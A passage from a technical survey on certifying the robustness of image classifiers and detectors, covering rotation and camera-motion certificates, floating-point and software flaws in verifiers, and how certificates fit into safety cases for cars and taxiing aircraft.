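5. Pass the lines for all the pixels to an ordinary verifier as an extra first layer of the network. If the right label wins throughout every interval, the picture has a certificate for the whole range.

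The fourth step uses checks at a finite number of angles to give a guarantee for every angle in the range. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 + 0.1θ² for angles between 0° and 1°. Its values at 0°, 0.5° and 1° are 0.5, 0.525 and 0.6. The line 0.45 + 0.15θ is a possible lower limit because it passes through the last two values and below the first, but at 0.75° it is 0.00625 above the curve. If the tool checks the midpoints of ten equal parts of the interval, the largest excess it finds is 0.00625. Every angle is within 0.05° of a check, and the gap between line and curve changes by at most 0.15 per degree, so the line is nowhere too high by more than 0.00625 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.01375. Lowering it by that amount makes it a valid lower limit at every angle.

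Short intervals matter because a curve is nearly straight over a small range. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30° either way, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the digits with six-degree intervals and 98% with one-degree intervals. Covering that range takes only 60 one-degree intervals, whereas halving a CIFAR-10 pixel ball along every axis would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. The advantage over pixel balls shrinks as parameters are added, since ten intervals for each of the six ways a camera can move or turn make a million pieces.

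### How many pictures get a certificate?

The table gives Super-DeepG's results for rotation. As with certified accuracy, a picture counts only if the network labels it correctly and keeps that label throughout the range of angles.

| Test set | Range of angles | Correct without rotation | Correct and certified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
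| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 26.0% | 13.0% | 1.28 |

The first two rows come from 100 pictures each, so the sampling margin is 12.2 points. The TinyImageNet network, which classifies small versions of ImageNet photographs, was trained specially for certification. On a TinyImageNet network without such training, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 pictures. DeepG, the older method that Super-DeepG builds on, also certified 65% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but took about 40 minutes per picture. It was slower partly because it cannot use a graphics processor.

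On CIFAR-10, 88% of the network's correct answers were certified for every rotation of up to ten degrees. For the best recent network trained with interval bounds, about two thirds of correct answers are certified at an L∞ radius of 8/255 (35.8% of images certified, out of 53.7% classified correctly). The networks and guarantees differ, but the comparison shows that a transformation can change pixel values a lot and still be relatively easy to certify.

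The assumption that the true label stays constant is also easier to defend. A stop sign that leans by five degrees is still a stop sign. For a range of ±30°, a developer can check nearly everything the certificate covers by looking at 61 pictures at one-degree steps, whereas nobody can look through all the images in a pixel ball. The assumption can still fail if the range is too wide. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, an arrow that means "straight ahead" comes to mean "turn right", and a strong blur can make a speed limit of 30 indistinguishable from one of 80.

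The lines around each pixel's curve also enclose some pictures that no rotation produces. If one of these belonged to another class, the certificate would prove that the classifier mislabels it, but this would not matter to a user who cares only about rotations. The true label has to stay the same only across pictures that the physical change can produce.

A rotation certificate still depends on the premise that the network labels the unrotated picture correctly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues explicitly assume this. The same premise applies to the MetaRoom benchmark, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses for small camera movements around indoor objects in 20 classes. The required label is the one at the camera's starting position, and the benchmark supplies networks that classify the image from that position correctly.

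### Does the formula match the camera?

These certificates assume the formula g, which certificates for pixel balls do not need. Rotating an image by five degrees imitates a camera rolling around its line of sight. A camera that turns sideways or moves along the road also changes the perspective, and near objects shift more than distant ones.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extend the method to these movements for flat scenes such as traffic signs and road markings. A homography is the formula that relates two views of a flat surface. In their example, one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by ten degrees. They assume that the lens distortion is known and that nothing comes between the camera and the surface as the view changes. The scene does not have to be flat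 if the camera only turns about its own centre. MetaRoom avoids the flatness assumption but requires a dense three-dimensional scan of the scene. It also gives each pixel a separate range, so it loses the advantage of moving pixels together.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competitions on 100 pictures from each of three datasets. The table shows the percentage of pictures that were classified correctly and certified for rotations between 0° and 5°.

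| Turn | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (around the line of sight) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (sideways) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

For MNIST, the yaw figure fell from 76% at one degree to zero at ten. Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks can be highly vulnerable to camera motion, but some of the failures may come from the certifier. The roll figure on MNIST was 61%, whereas Super-DeepG certified 98% of digits for the same kind of change over a range twelve times as wide, though on a different network and with much finer splitting. A failure can also come from a picture inside the bounds that no camera movement would produce. Most or all of the 178 problems that ran out of time unanswered were traffic sign problems.

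They also examined a network that judges whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The network was not trained for robustness. The method certified 16% of test pictures for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of up to one degree. An aircraft landing at 60 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two thousandths of a second, so even when a picture is certified, the certificate gives little assurance about the next frame.

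Another difficulty is that a camera turning to the right captures more of the street on that side, which the original photograph does not contain, so the formula must fill that area with made-up pixels. When Durand and colleagues filled it with black, they certified 34% of CIFAR-10 pictures for a yaw of up to 2.5°. Repeating or reflecting the edge pixels instead raised this to 42%. None of these methods can show a pedestrian who was standing just outside the original frame.

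Blur formulas have a similar weakness. Suppose a full camera shake smears a bright dot evenly over five pixels. A formula that treats half-strength blur as an equal blend of the sharp and blurred pictures puts 0.6 of the light in the middle pixel and 0.1 in each of the other four. A real camera that shook less would spread the light evenly over, say, three pixels, and no blend of the two pictures produces that result. A developer can certify each streak length separately, but has to know that this is necessary.

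Even with the right formula, a real photograph taken at an angle of five degrees will differ slightly from the calculated one, because the sensor adds fresh noise. The exact rotations form a thin curve through pixel space, and the noise moves the photograph off it. The bounds around the curve leave some room for this, but a developer who wants a guarantee for real photographs has to add a noise allowance to the range. The certificate also applies to only one original picture, so a certificate for one stop sign at every angle up to 30° does not cover another stop sign, or the same one in fog.

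### Object detectors

Perception systems in cars and aircraft need to locate objects as well as classify them. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The usual measure of whether a box is in the right place is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10-pixel boxes offset sideways by two pixels share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

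A certificate for a detector therefore guarantees a minimum overlap instead of an unchanged label. *VerifIoU* (2024) computes this minimum for a detector that draws one box around a runway. Bound propagation gives a range for each side of the box, but the worst overlap is not always at the same end of each range. As a box grows, its IoU with the runway rises until the box covers the runway, then falls as the box takes in extra area. Treating the IoU as a single function gave better results than bounding each of its arithmetic steps. *VerifIoU* leaves open how far from the runway the detector should be stable and how much overlap is enough, and no verifier can determine either.

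*COMMIT* (2024) does something similar for systems that combine several sensors to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects. It splits the range of a physical change into small intervals, finds a lower limit for each interval on the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, and reports the lowest of these limits.

Most practical detectors produce many overlapping boxes and then discard duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include this step for YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. Bound propagation on a network this large could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory, so they sample instead. They run the detector on random pictures from a pixel ball to estimate the range of its outputs, then check whether some box of the right class would survive the discarding step, with enough overlap,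 for every output in that range. If an output fails this check, they estimate whether the network can produce it. If it apparently cannot, they remove that output from the range and check again.

Their guarantee is weaker than a certificate such as randomized smoothing's, which covers every picture in the ball. With confidence 1 − β, the detector finds the object in at least a fraction 1 − α of pictures drawn at random from the ball. For α = 1% and β = 0.1%, their formula requires about 2,440 samples to estimate the output range, regardless of the network's size. But up to 1% of the pictures in the ball may still make the object disappear, and an attacker would look for those.

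The true box has the same role as the true label in certified accuracy, and somebody has to draw it. The property also allows false alarms, because it requires only one good box for the object. A detector that covered every picture with boxes of every class could satisfy it, much as the classifier that always answers "dog" is robust everywhere.

In detection, unlike classification, the correct output changes when the camera turns, because the runway moves across the picture and the correct box moves with it. A detector that always drew the same box would fail a certificate that compared its boxes with the runway's actual position, provided the runway moved far enough. Such a certificate would cover part of the changing condition for tracking, because the output has to follow the object's position. It would not cover whether the detector stops reporting a runway when there is none. Cohen,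 Ducoffe and colleagues name object detection as the next step for Super-DeepG.

### Letting a second network state the requirement

Many requirements have no formula with a few parameters. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, every way a stop sign can look. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose to let a second network stand in for the missing definition. If f controls a car and g is a network trained only to recognise stop signs, the requirement becomes

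if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Both networks consist of arithmetic, so a verifier can try to prove this for every possible input x, not just those in a ball around a tested picture. The check would also expose swapped labels in f, because f has to agree with something outside itself.

The guarantee for stop signs depends on how many of them g recognises. If labelled tests show that g recognises 98% of the stop signs the car will meet, a proof of the requirement guarantees that f brakes for at least 98% of them. The requirement doesn't cover the other 2%. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that g determines the class instead of the actual label. They advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. They suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks as references.

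Xie and colleagues used very small networks in their experiments, with at most a few dozen hidden units in the relevant test. They required f to return a class whenever g recognised it. On MNIST, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. On traffic signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, it proved the requirement in every case, which they attribute to the low resolution.

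The traffic sign result is surprising because the requirement covers meaningless static as well as signs, and two separately trained networks would have to agree on all of it. A possible explanation is that the second networks seldom or never answered "yes". If g always answers "no", the requirement is true for any f, however bad. Such a proof is therefore informative only alongside a measurement of how often g recognises real examples.

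Counterexamples may also be noise that no camera would produce. To exclude them, Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder trained on the same kind of pictures and consider only inputs that it can rebuild accurately. But this makes another network part of the specification. When the specification required confident answers on realistic inputs, as defined by the autoencoder, the verifier found counterexamples for every network.

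Mangal's group objected earlier that an attacker can fool a judging network together with the classifier, and that objection applies here too. If a sticker makes g fail to detect a stop sign, the requirement no longer constrains f, and the attack succeeds if f also fails to detect the sign. Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification based on such a judge is always unsound. They are right if the certificate is supposed to be about stop signs, but the proof about f and g remains valid. The 98% guarantee in the example also holds as long as the tests of g represent the signs the car will meet, though an attacker can break that condition. The objection is much weaker for rotation, because an angle has an exact formula and no network has to judge it.

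A developer who trusts g can more simply run it in the car and brake whenever it outputs "yes", which meets the requirement for any f without a proof. The proof is useful mainly when g is too slow or needs too much computing power to run in service, but so far verifiers can handle only networks much smaller than the ones that drive cars.

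## Does the proof hold for the network that is actually deployed?

Most certificates are proofs about an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds almost every result. This difference rarely seems to matter for ordinary networks at the usual radii, but someone who controls the weights can exploit it. Certifiers can also produce false certificates because of bugs or faulty reasoning.

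### How the order of addition can change a label

Computers usually store a network's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24, so it can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but not 16,777,217. When a result doesn't fit, the computer rounds it to a nearby number that does. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a different sum.

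Suppose a network's score for "yield" is 0.5, and its score for "stop" is the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1, so a proof over real numbers gives "stop" a margin of 0.5.

| Calculation | After the first step | Score for "stop" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, add 1 before subtracting | 16,777,216 | 0 | yield |
| 32-bit, subtract before adding 1 | 0 | 1 | stop |
| 64-bit, add 1 before subtracting | 16,777,217 | 1 | stop |

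The order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and how many pictures the program handles at once. On some systems it varies from run to run, so this network could give the same picture two different labels.

Kaulen and colleagues report a milder form of the problem from the 2025 verification competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. This raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495, most of them from a single tool.

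### Networks built to fool a verifier

Many verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that each range contains the exact result. But the deployed network's result can still fall outside the range. In the example, a verifier that does the subtraction first gets a range containing only 1, while a 32-bit network that adds the 1 first gets 0.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this gap to build an attack. They took a robustly trained MNIST network and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. Depending on the result, the network either works normally, with 98.11% test accuracy, or gives wrong answers, with 0.11% accuracy. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 digits. In the table, a configuration counts as fooled if it certified any digit despite the hidden behaviour.

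| Trigger for the wrong answers | Tested settings that set it off | Configurations fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The eight settings combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten pictures. In one case, the same network on the same graphics processor scored 0.11% when given pictures one at a time and 98.11% when given them in batches of ten.

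None of the tested settings activated the hardest trigger, so that row shows only a possible failure. Szász and colleagues reply that a verifier should cover every order, because the orders a complex system might use are very hard to list. Since they designed these networks to deceive, the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary networks. The results matter most to a user who downloads a network from an untrusted source and relies on a verifier to vet it.

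### Does rounding matter in ordinary networks?

Lipschitz certificates usually understate the distance to the nearest label change, and this margin might protect them from rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether it does on three networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The certifier calculated with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

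Murray found 30 false certificates for each network by searching next to the points where the label changes. Their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. An attack on the certified test pictures found no false certificates at the networks' standard L2 radii, which range from 0.141 to 0.3. An attack can miss false certificates, but there are probably few here because the rounding errors were tiny and most pictures passed the check by a comfortable margin.

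Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights so that it adds a million to every value leaving the last hidden layer and cancels the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave less room for small digits, so the rounding errors are about a million times larger. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits. For 24 of these, Murray found a picture within the certified radius that received a different label. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of all CIFAR-10 certificates. The true numbers may be higher, because the search was not exhaustive.

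### Bugs in certifiers

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two bugs and a floating-point flaw in a Lipschitz certifier that Klas Leino and colleagues had published in 2021:

- The program underestimated the Lipschitz constant of layers with small weights, because it added a small number to avoid dividing by zero. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits.
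- The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on a tie, where the slightest change can alter the label. An attacker who knows the weights can search for one.
- For weights of around 10⁻³⁸, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the program certified every output at every radius.

The program also estimated each layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. A sound certificate needs an upper bound on the constant, so the method would not guarantee soundness even if it were implemented correctly.

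Well-established verifiers have had bugs too. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edges of certain balls while resisting attacks elsewhere in them. This gave them 206 balls, each with a known counterexample that standard attacks could not find. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the 2025 competition, each falsely certified 10 of these balls in one mode. A 2023 version of the verifier Marabou falsely certified 29.

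α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they used the same software library. It assumed that a layer which averages over a small window always moves the window by its full width, and gave wrong bounds when this was false. The developers have fixed the library. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

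### An error in the method

Code can follow a published method exactly and still issue false certificates if the method is wrong. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) found such an error in cascading ensembles, which run several classifiers in a fixed order and return the first certified answer along with its certificate. The table shows how this can fail for two pictures within ε of each other.

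| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture x | yield, no certificate | stop, certified | stop, certified |
| Picture x′ | yield, certified | stop, no certificate | yield, certified |

Each classifier keeps its label throughout the ball, so all the certificates for the two classifiers are true. But the cascade's certificates are false, because inside the ball it switches from one classifier to the other, which gives a different label.

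The error had a large effect on published results. One MNIST cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 96.33% at an L∞ radius of 0.1, compared with 95.54% for its best single member. Mangal and colleagues found adversarial examples for 88.71% of the digits the cascade classified correctly and certified, and its accuracy under attack was 11.17%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, their attack refuted 10% to 12% of such certificates.

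They also give a sound alternative, in which the classifiers vote. The ensemble certifies the winner only if its certified votes outnumber the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. In the table, there is one certified vote for "stop" at x and one uncertified vote, so the ensemble would issue no certificate.

### The failure probability of smoothing

A randomized smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if a developer deploys the faster base classifier. The smoothed classifier's label is the one the base classifier assigns most often across all possible noisy copies of the input, but a deployed program can only estimate that label from a limited number of copies.

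This matters most near the edge of the certified ball. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and a top label that wins 99% of the noisy copies, the radius was about 1.16. At a distance of 1.15, the formula guarantees the top label only about 51% of the copies. If its share is that low and there are two labels, a vote among 101 copies picks the wrong one about 42% of the time. A program can abstain when the vote is close, but then it gives no classification for those inputs.

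The certificate can also be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.001 per picture in the original 2019 experiments. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second produces 10,000 in under six minutes, and the expected number of wrong certificates among them is up to 10. If each certificate failed independently with probability 0.001, the chance that all 10,000 were valid would be about 1 in 22,000.

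Ten bad certificates in 10,000 change a measured certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, much less than the sampling margin of 1.2 points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for that many pictures. They matter more if a developer claims that every certificate is valid. The developer can make that claim for 10,000 pictures with 99.9% confidence by lowering the failure probability to one in ten million per picture. With 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, this reduces the largest possible radius only from about 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

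### Remedies and their costs

Murray's remedy for rounding is to require a larger margin. Let L now limit how fast the margin between the winning label and a rival can change. The new check requires

margin − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the margin at the original picture and E₂ limits it anywhere in the ball. Both are needed because the proof goes from the rounded margin at x to the exact one, uses the Lipschitz constant to reach x′, and then returns to a rounded margin there. In the two-input network from earlier sections, the margin at (0.6, 0.2) is 1.0 and L is 3 × √2. For ε = 0.2 this leaves 0.151, so the certificate survives if E₁ and E₂ add up to less than that.

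The table shows how much certified accuracy 32-bit networks lose. The last column covers the case where the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and uses the measurements to tighten the two limits.

| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
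| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its pictures are numerically large compared with the radius, and the limits on rounding error grow with the size of the input. The check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and took less than 15 milliseconds per picture on a laptop. Its error limits hold for any order of addition, so it also covers the changes of order that Szász's group exploited, provided the developer knows the number format. It doesn't cover hardware that departs from the standard rounding rules, and it certified nothing with 16-bit numbers.

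Accounting for rounding can reduce the certified accuracy of bound propagation much more. Murray also tested ERAN, a verifier that accounts for rounding in the network. On four of five networks, its 32-bit version had a certified accuracy of 0.02% or less, compared with 41% to 74% for the same method when it ignored rounding.

Tobler's group wrote a Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to rule out bugs. The checker confirmed that the code certifies an output only if the network, in exact arithmetic, assigns the same label throughout the ball. The verified program certified 95.74% of MNIST digits, almost the same as the 95.76% certified by Leino's unverified one. Its main drawback was the time needed to compute the Lipschitz constants, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Each output then took only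 about 8 milliseconds to certify.

Murray reduced the 19 hours to about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its rounding errors. A proof checker has confirmed the mathematics of this method, but not the Python program that carries it out. Users must therefore choose between verified code that ignores rounding in the network and unverified code that accounts for it. Both programs handle only simple fully connected networks, and neither checks whether the label is right. The CIFAR-10 network in these tests classified 57.7% of pictures correctly.

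A verifier can also output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing tools work only with particular verifiers, so they can't check the results of most others.

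## What can a safety case claim on the strength of certificates?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the safety case for a car that reads stop signs, certificates can support one premise, that the classifier's output stays the same under certain small disturbances to certain pictures. The developer has to support the other premises with labelled pictures, measurements of the camera and tests of the vehicle.

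### Claims that link certificates to safety

Huang and Kwiatkowska's group first linked robustness to safety by definition, calling a stable decision "safe". Later authors assert the link as a fact about real systems. Mangal and colleagues describe resistance to norm-bounded attacks as "a minimal requirement for safe application of models in security-critical domains", and write that making a perception classifier more robust can have "a direct impact on the safety of the overall system".

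Similar claims appear in guidance for engineers. In *Verification of the learned model*, part of the safety-case guidance published by the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, Grese and Pasareanu recommend checking networks with verifiers such as Marabou "to provide better safety guarantees". They acknowledge that local robustness covers only small regions around individual inputs. To get larger regions, they suggest grouping inputs that share a recorded label into clusters and using the verifier to find how far from each cluster's centre the network's label stays constant. They call the results "safe regions" and propose using them as run-time guards.

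That name overstates what the verifier proves, which is only that the classifier's label stays the same within the region. The developer has to assume that the correct label also stays the same away from the recorded inputs, and this assumption becomes harder to defend as the region grows.

Some researchers who study whole systems are more cautious. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) review two ways of making perception safer: robust training followed by verification, and monitoring the network in service. They observe that "neither of the two approaches guarantees successful predictions on sets of inputs".

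### Minimum requirement or security theatre?

Mangal and colleagues begin their defence of certification with physical attacks, such as patterned eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a car's network classify stop signs as speed limit signs. They doubt that larger networks and more data will remove the weakness, because natural image collections rarely contain adversarial examples and the largest networks are still vulnerable. Ordinary defences last only until someone finds a better attack. A certificate holds against every attack within the ball it covers, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

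Mangal's group argue that such guarantees need not reduce accuracy, though many researchers believe they must. They cite a theorem that Klas Leino published in 2023, which goes further than the result of Yang's group on well-separated classes. It states that one of the accurate and robust classifiers also has a Lipschitz certificate that gives the exact distance to the nearest label change. The theorem doesn't show how to find this classifier by training, and Mangal's group admit that this may be hard and may need a larger network. In practice certified accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy, as the ImageNet results of Hu's group show.

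The claim about system safety matters most for a safety case, but it has the weakest support. Mangal and colleagues themselves call the effect of a model's robustness on the larger system relatively unexplored. They combine the correlation between local robustness and accuracy, described earlier, with the observation that more accurate perception gave stronger safety guarantees in studies of whole systems.

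Making a network more robust doesn't necessarily make the system safer, because robust training can reduce overall accuracy, as it did for the traffic-sign detector that Dong's group tested. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), one of the system studies that Mangal's group cite, did not use robustness certificates.

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They expect the word "guarantee" to make people relax and perhaps leave out other protections. A certificate covers only small changes to the input of a trained network. It does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger controls the output, or one who steals the model.

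Even for small changes, a certificate in one norm may guarantee little against an attack measured in another. Cullen's group give a formula for converting between norms. By that formula, an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture rules out L∞ attacks only up to 0.5 ÷ √150,528, which is about 0.0013, or a third of one grey level.

They also complain that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing a method. Papers seldom compare the memory, time and parallel hardware that different methods need, and the annual competition leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Most results come from a few standard test sets, which may not resemble a user's data. The radius is also hard to interpret, because a ball of radius 2 might contain every other picture a user has or none of them.

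A defender can reply that partial protection is better than none. Cullen's group concede this, but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. Their evidence is thin, because they cite research on how people respond to privacy guarantees but no study of how users respond to robustness certificates.

Mangal's group mainly defends a line of research, while Cullen's group warns against relying on that research's present results. A developer can agree with both and include certificates in a safety case while stating exactly which premise they support.

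### An argument for a stop-sign classifier

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a car's classifier misreads at most a certain share of the car's pictures of stop signs. The developer tests the classifier on 10,000 such pictures, computes certificates for them, and makes an allowance for each way the argument could fail. The table lists the argument's premises, with invented figures for the allowances.

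| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Allowance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stable outputs: the label is constant in the ball | Certificates for the test pictures | 2.0 (pictures misclassified or without a certificate) |
| Correct labels: the recorded label is the true class | Several people label each picture independently | 0.3 |
| Label constancy: the true class is constant in the ball | People judge altered pictures, including distant and faint signs | 0.2 |
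| Representative data: the test pictures match those in service | Records of where, when and in what weather the car will drive | 1.2 (sampling margin only) |
| Faithful code: the deployed program behaves as the proof assumes | Limits on rounding error, a checked certifier, tests on the car's own hardware | 0.1 |
| Disturbances stay within the certified set | Measurements of camera noise, and an analysis of what attackers can do | 1.0 |
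| The vehicle tolerates the remaining errors | Analysis and road tests of the whole vehicle | None (applies to the total) |

The certificate supports only the first premise. Even the 2.0 points in that row depend on labels, as certified accuracy always does.

The allowances add up to 4.8%, so the classifier misreads at most about one picture in 21. Adding them is cautious, since several problems may affect the same picture. The sampling margin holds with 95% confidence, but it does not allow for snow if the developer took all the pictures in summer.

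The same data may support a stronger claim without certificates. If the pictures represent service conditions, they already include ordinary rain, blur and camera noise. Suppose the network labels 99.5% of them correctly. Adding the 0.5% of errors, the sampling margin and the allowance for wrong labels gives an upper limit of 2.0% on the error rate, less than half the 4.8% obtained from certificates. The certificate-based limit is higher because correct answers without a certificate count as failures and because it allows for the worst disturbance in every ball.

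Certificates become useful when somebody can choose the disturbance, because a test set cannot represent an attacker's choices. But the allowance of 1.0 point for disturbances outside the ball then has no statistical basis, because an attacker who can reach the sign can choose a disturbance outside the ball. For example, a sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 colour values by half the full scale moves the picture by an L2 distance of √1,200 × 0.5, or about 17, while the ball's radius is 0.5.

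A misread picture need not cause an accident, since the car takes many pictures as it approaches the sign. If the car misses the sign only after misreading three pictures in a row, and the errors are independent, the probability of missing it is at most 0.048³, or about one in 9,000. But the same fog or sticker is likely to affect all three pictures, and if the errors always occur together, the limit stays at one in 21. The developer has to measure how errors cluster, because certificates for single pictures do not provide this information.

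Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Grese and Pasareanu describe targeted robustness, which rules out one particular wrong label within a radius. Their example is a classifier of drivers' reaction times that must not label a fast reaction as slow. For a road sign, a developer might prove that small changes cannot turn "stop" into "speed limit 80", without ruling out "yield". This is easier to prove than full local robustness and closer to what the vehicle needs, but the classifier still has to read the original picture correctly.

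### How an aircraft can leave the taxiway

System-level proofs address the last premise directly, by calculating what perception errors do to the vehicle. The clearest example concerns TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet receives a camera picture and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed the system in three steps, building on the DeepDECS method described earlier:

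1. Run the network on 11,108 labelled pictures and count how often it gives each answer for each true position and heading. The resulting table of counts is called a confusion matrix. To keep it small, they divided positions into five ranges and headings into three (left, straight and right).
2. Replace the camera and the network with a random process that makes the same mistakes at the same rates.
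3. Add the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees.

The network's size does not matter in this analysis, because only its answers enter the model.

Păsăreanu's group also added a run-time guard. They looked for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and had the system take another picture whenever such a pattern appeared. About 82% of the pictures passed the guard. Heading accuracy was 76% on those pictures, compared with 70% on all pictures, and position accuracy was 66%, compared with 62%.

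The effect on safety is small enough to calculate by hand for two moves. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. In the model, it exceeds the permitted angle if it turns right twice in a row. The published error rates give these probabilities:

| Event | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| The first move is a needless right turn | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| The next move is another right turn | 3.7% | 1.8% |
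| Both happen | 0.98% | 0.43% |

Turning left twice adds almost nothing. The guard therefore more than halves the risk over two moves because it removes many of the errors that lead to the second turn, although it raises heading accuracy by only six percentage points.

Păsăreanu and colleagues mention local robustness as another possible safeguard. They could not use a ready-made robustness check, partly because TaxiNet outputs numerical estimates rather than labels, and partly because they had no access to the training data.

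The analysis assumes that the test pictures are representative, that conditions do not change, and that the result of each check is independent of the one before. The system aborts after ten failed checks in a row, which happens about 3 times in 100 million if the checks are independent. On a dark taxiway the checks might well fail together, and aborts could then be much more common.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues separated the TaxiNet pictures by lighting. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. They calculated the highest probability of failure over two 20-step stretches for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

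| Lighting in the two stretches | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark pictures pooled | 30.7% |

An assessor who saw only the pooled result would overestimate the risk in daylight tenfold and seriously underestimate it in the dark. Whether the data are representative can therefore affect the conclusion far more than the choice of certifier. All of these figures are far too high for carrying passengers, but the system is experimental and the aircraft models are simplified.

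### Deriving what perception has to get right

A safe system doesn't always need a correct answer from its network. A second TaxiNet paper by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), leaves the network out of the analysis and calculates which sequences of answers would keep the aircraft safe. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and heading further right. With positions divided into three ranges, the network has nine possible answers. Three of them are acceptable because each makes the controller turn left, though only one of the three matches the aircraft's true state.

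These requirements can serve as a run-time monitor that stops the system when the network's answers violate them. The aircraft in the model is then certain to stay safe, however bad the network is. But the monitor will almost certainly stop the system eventually, although this takes longer with a more accurate network.

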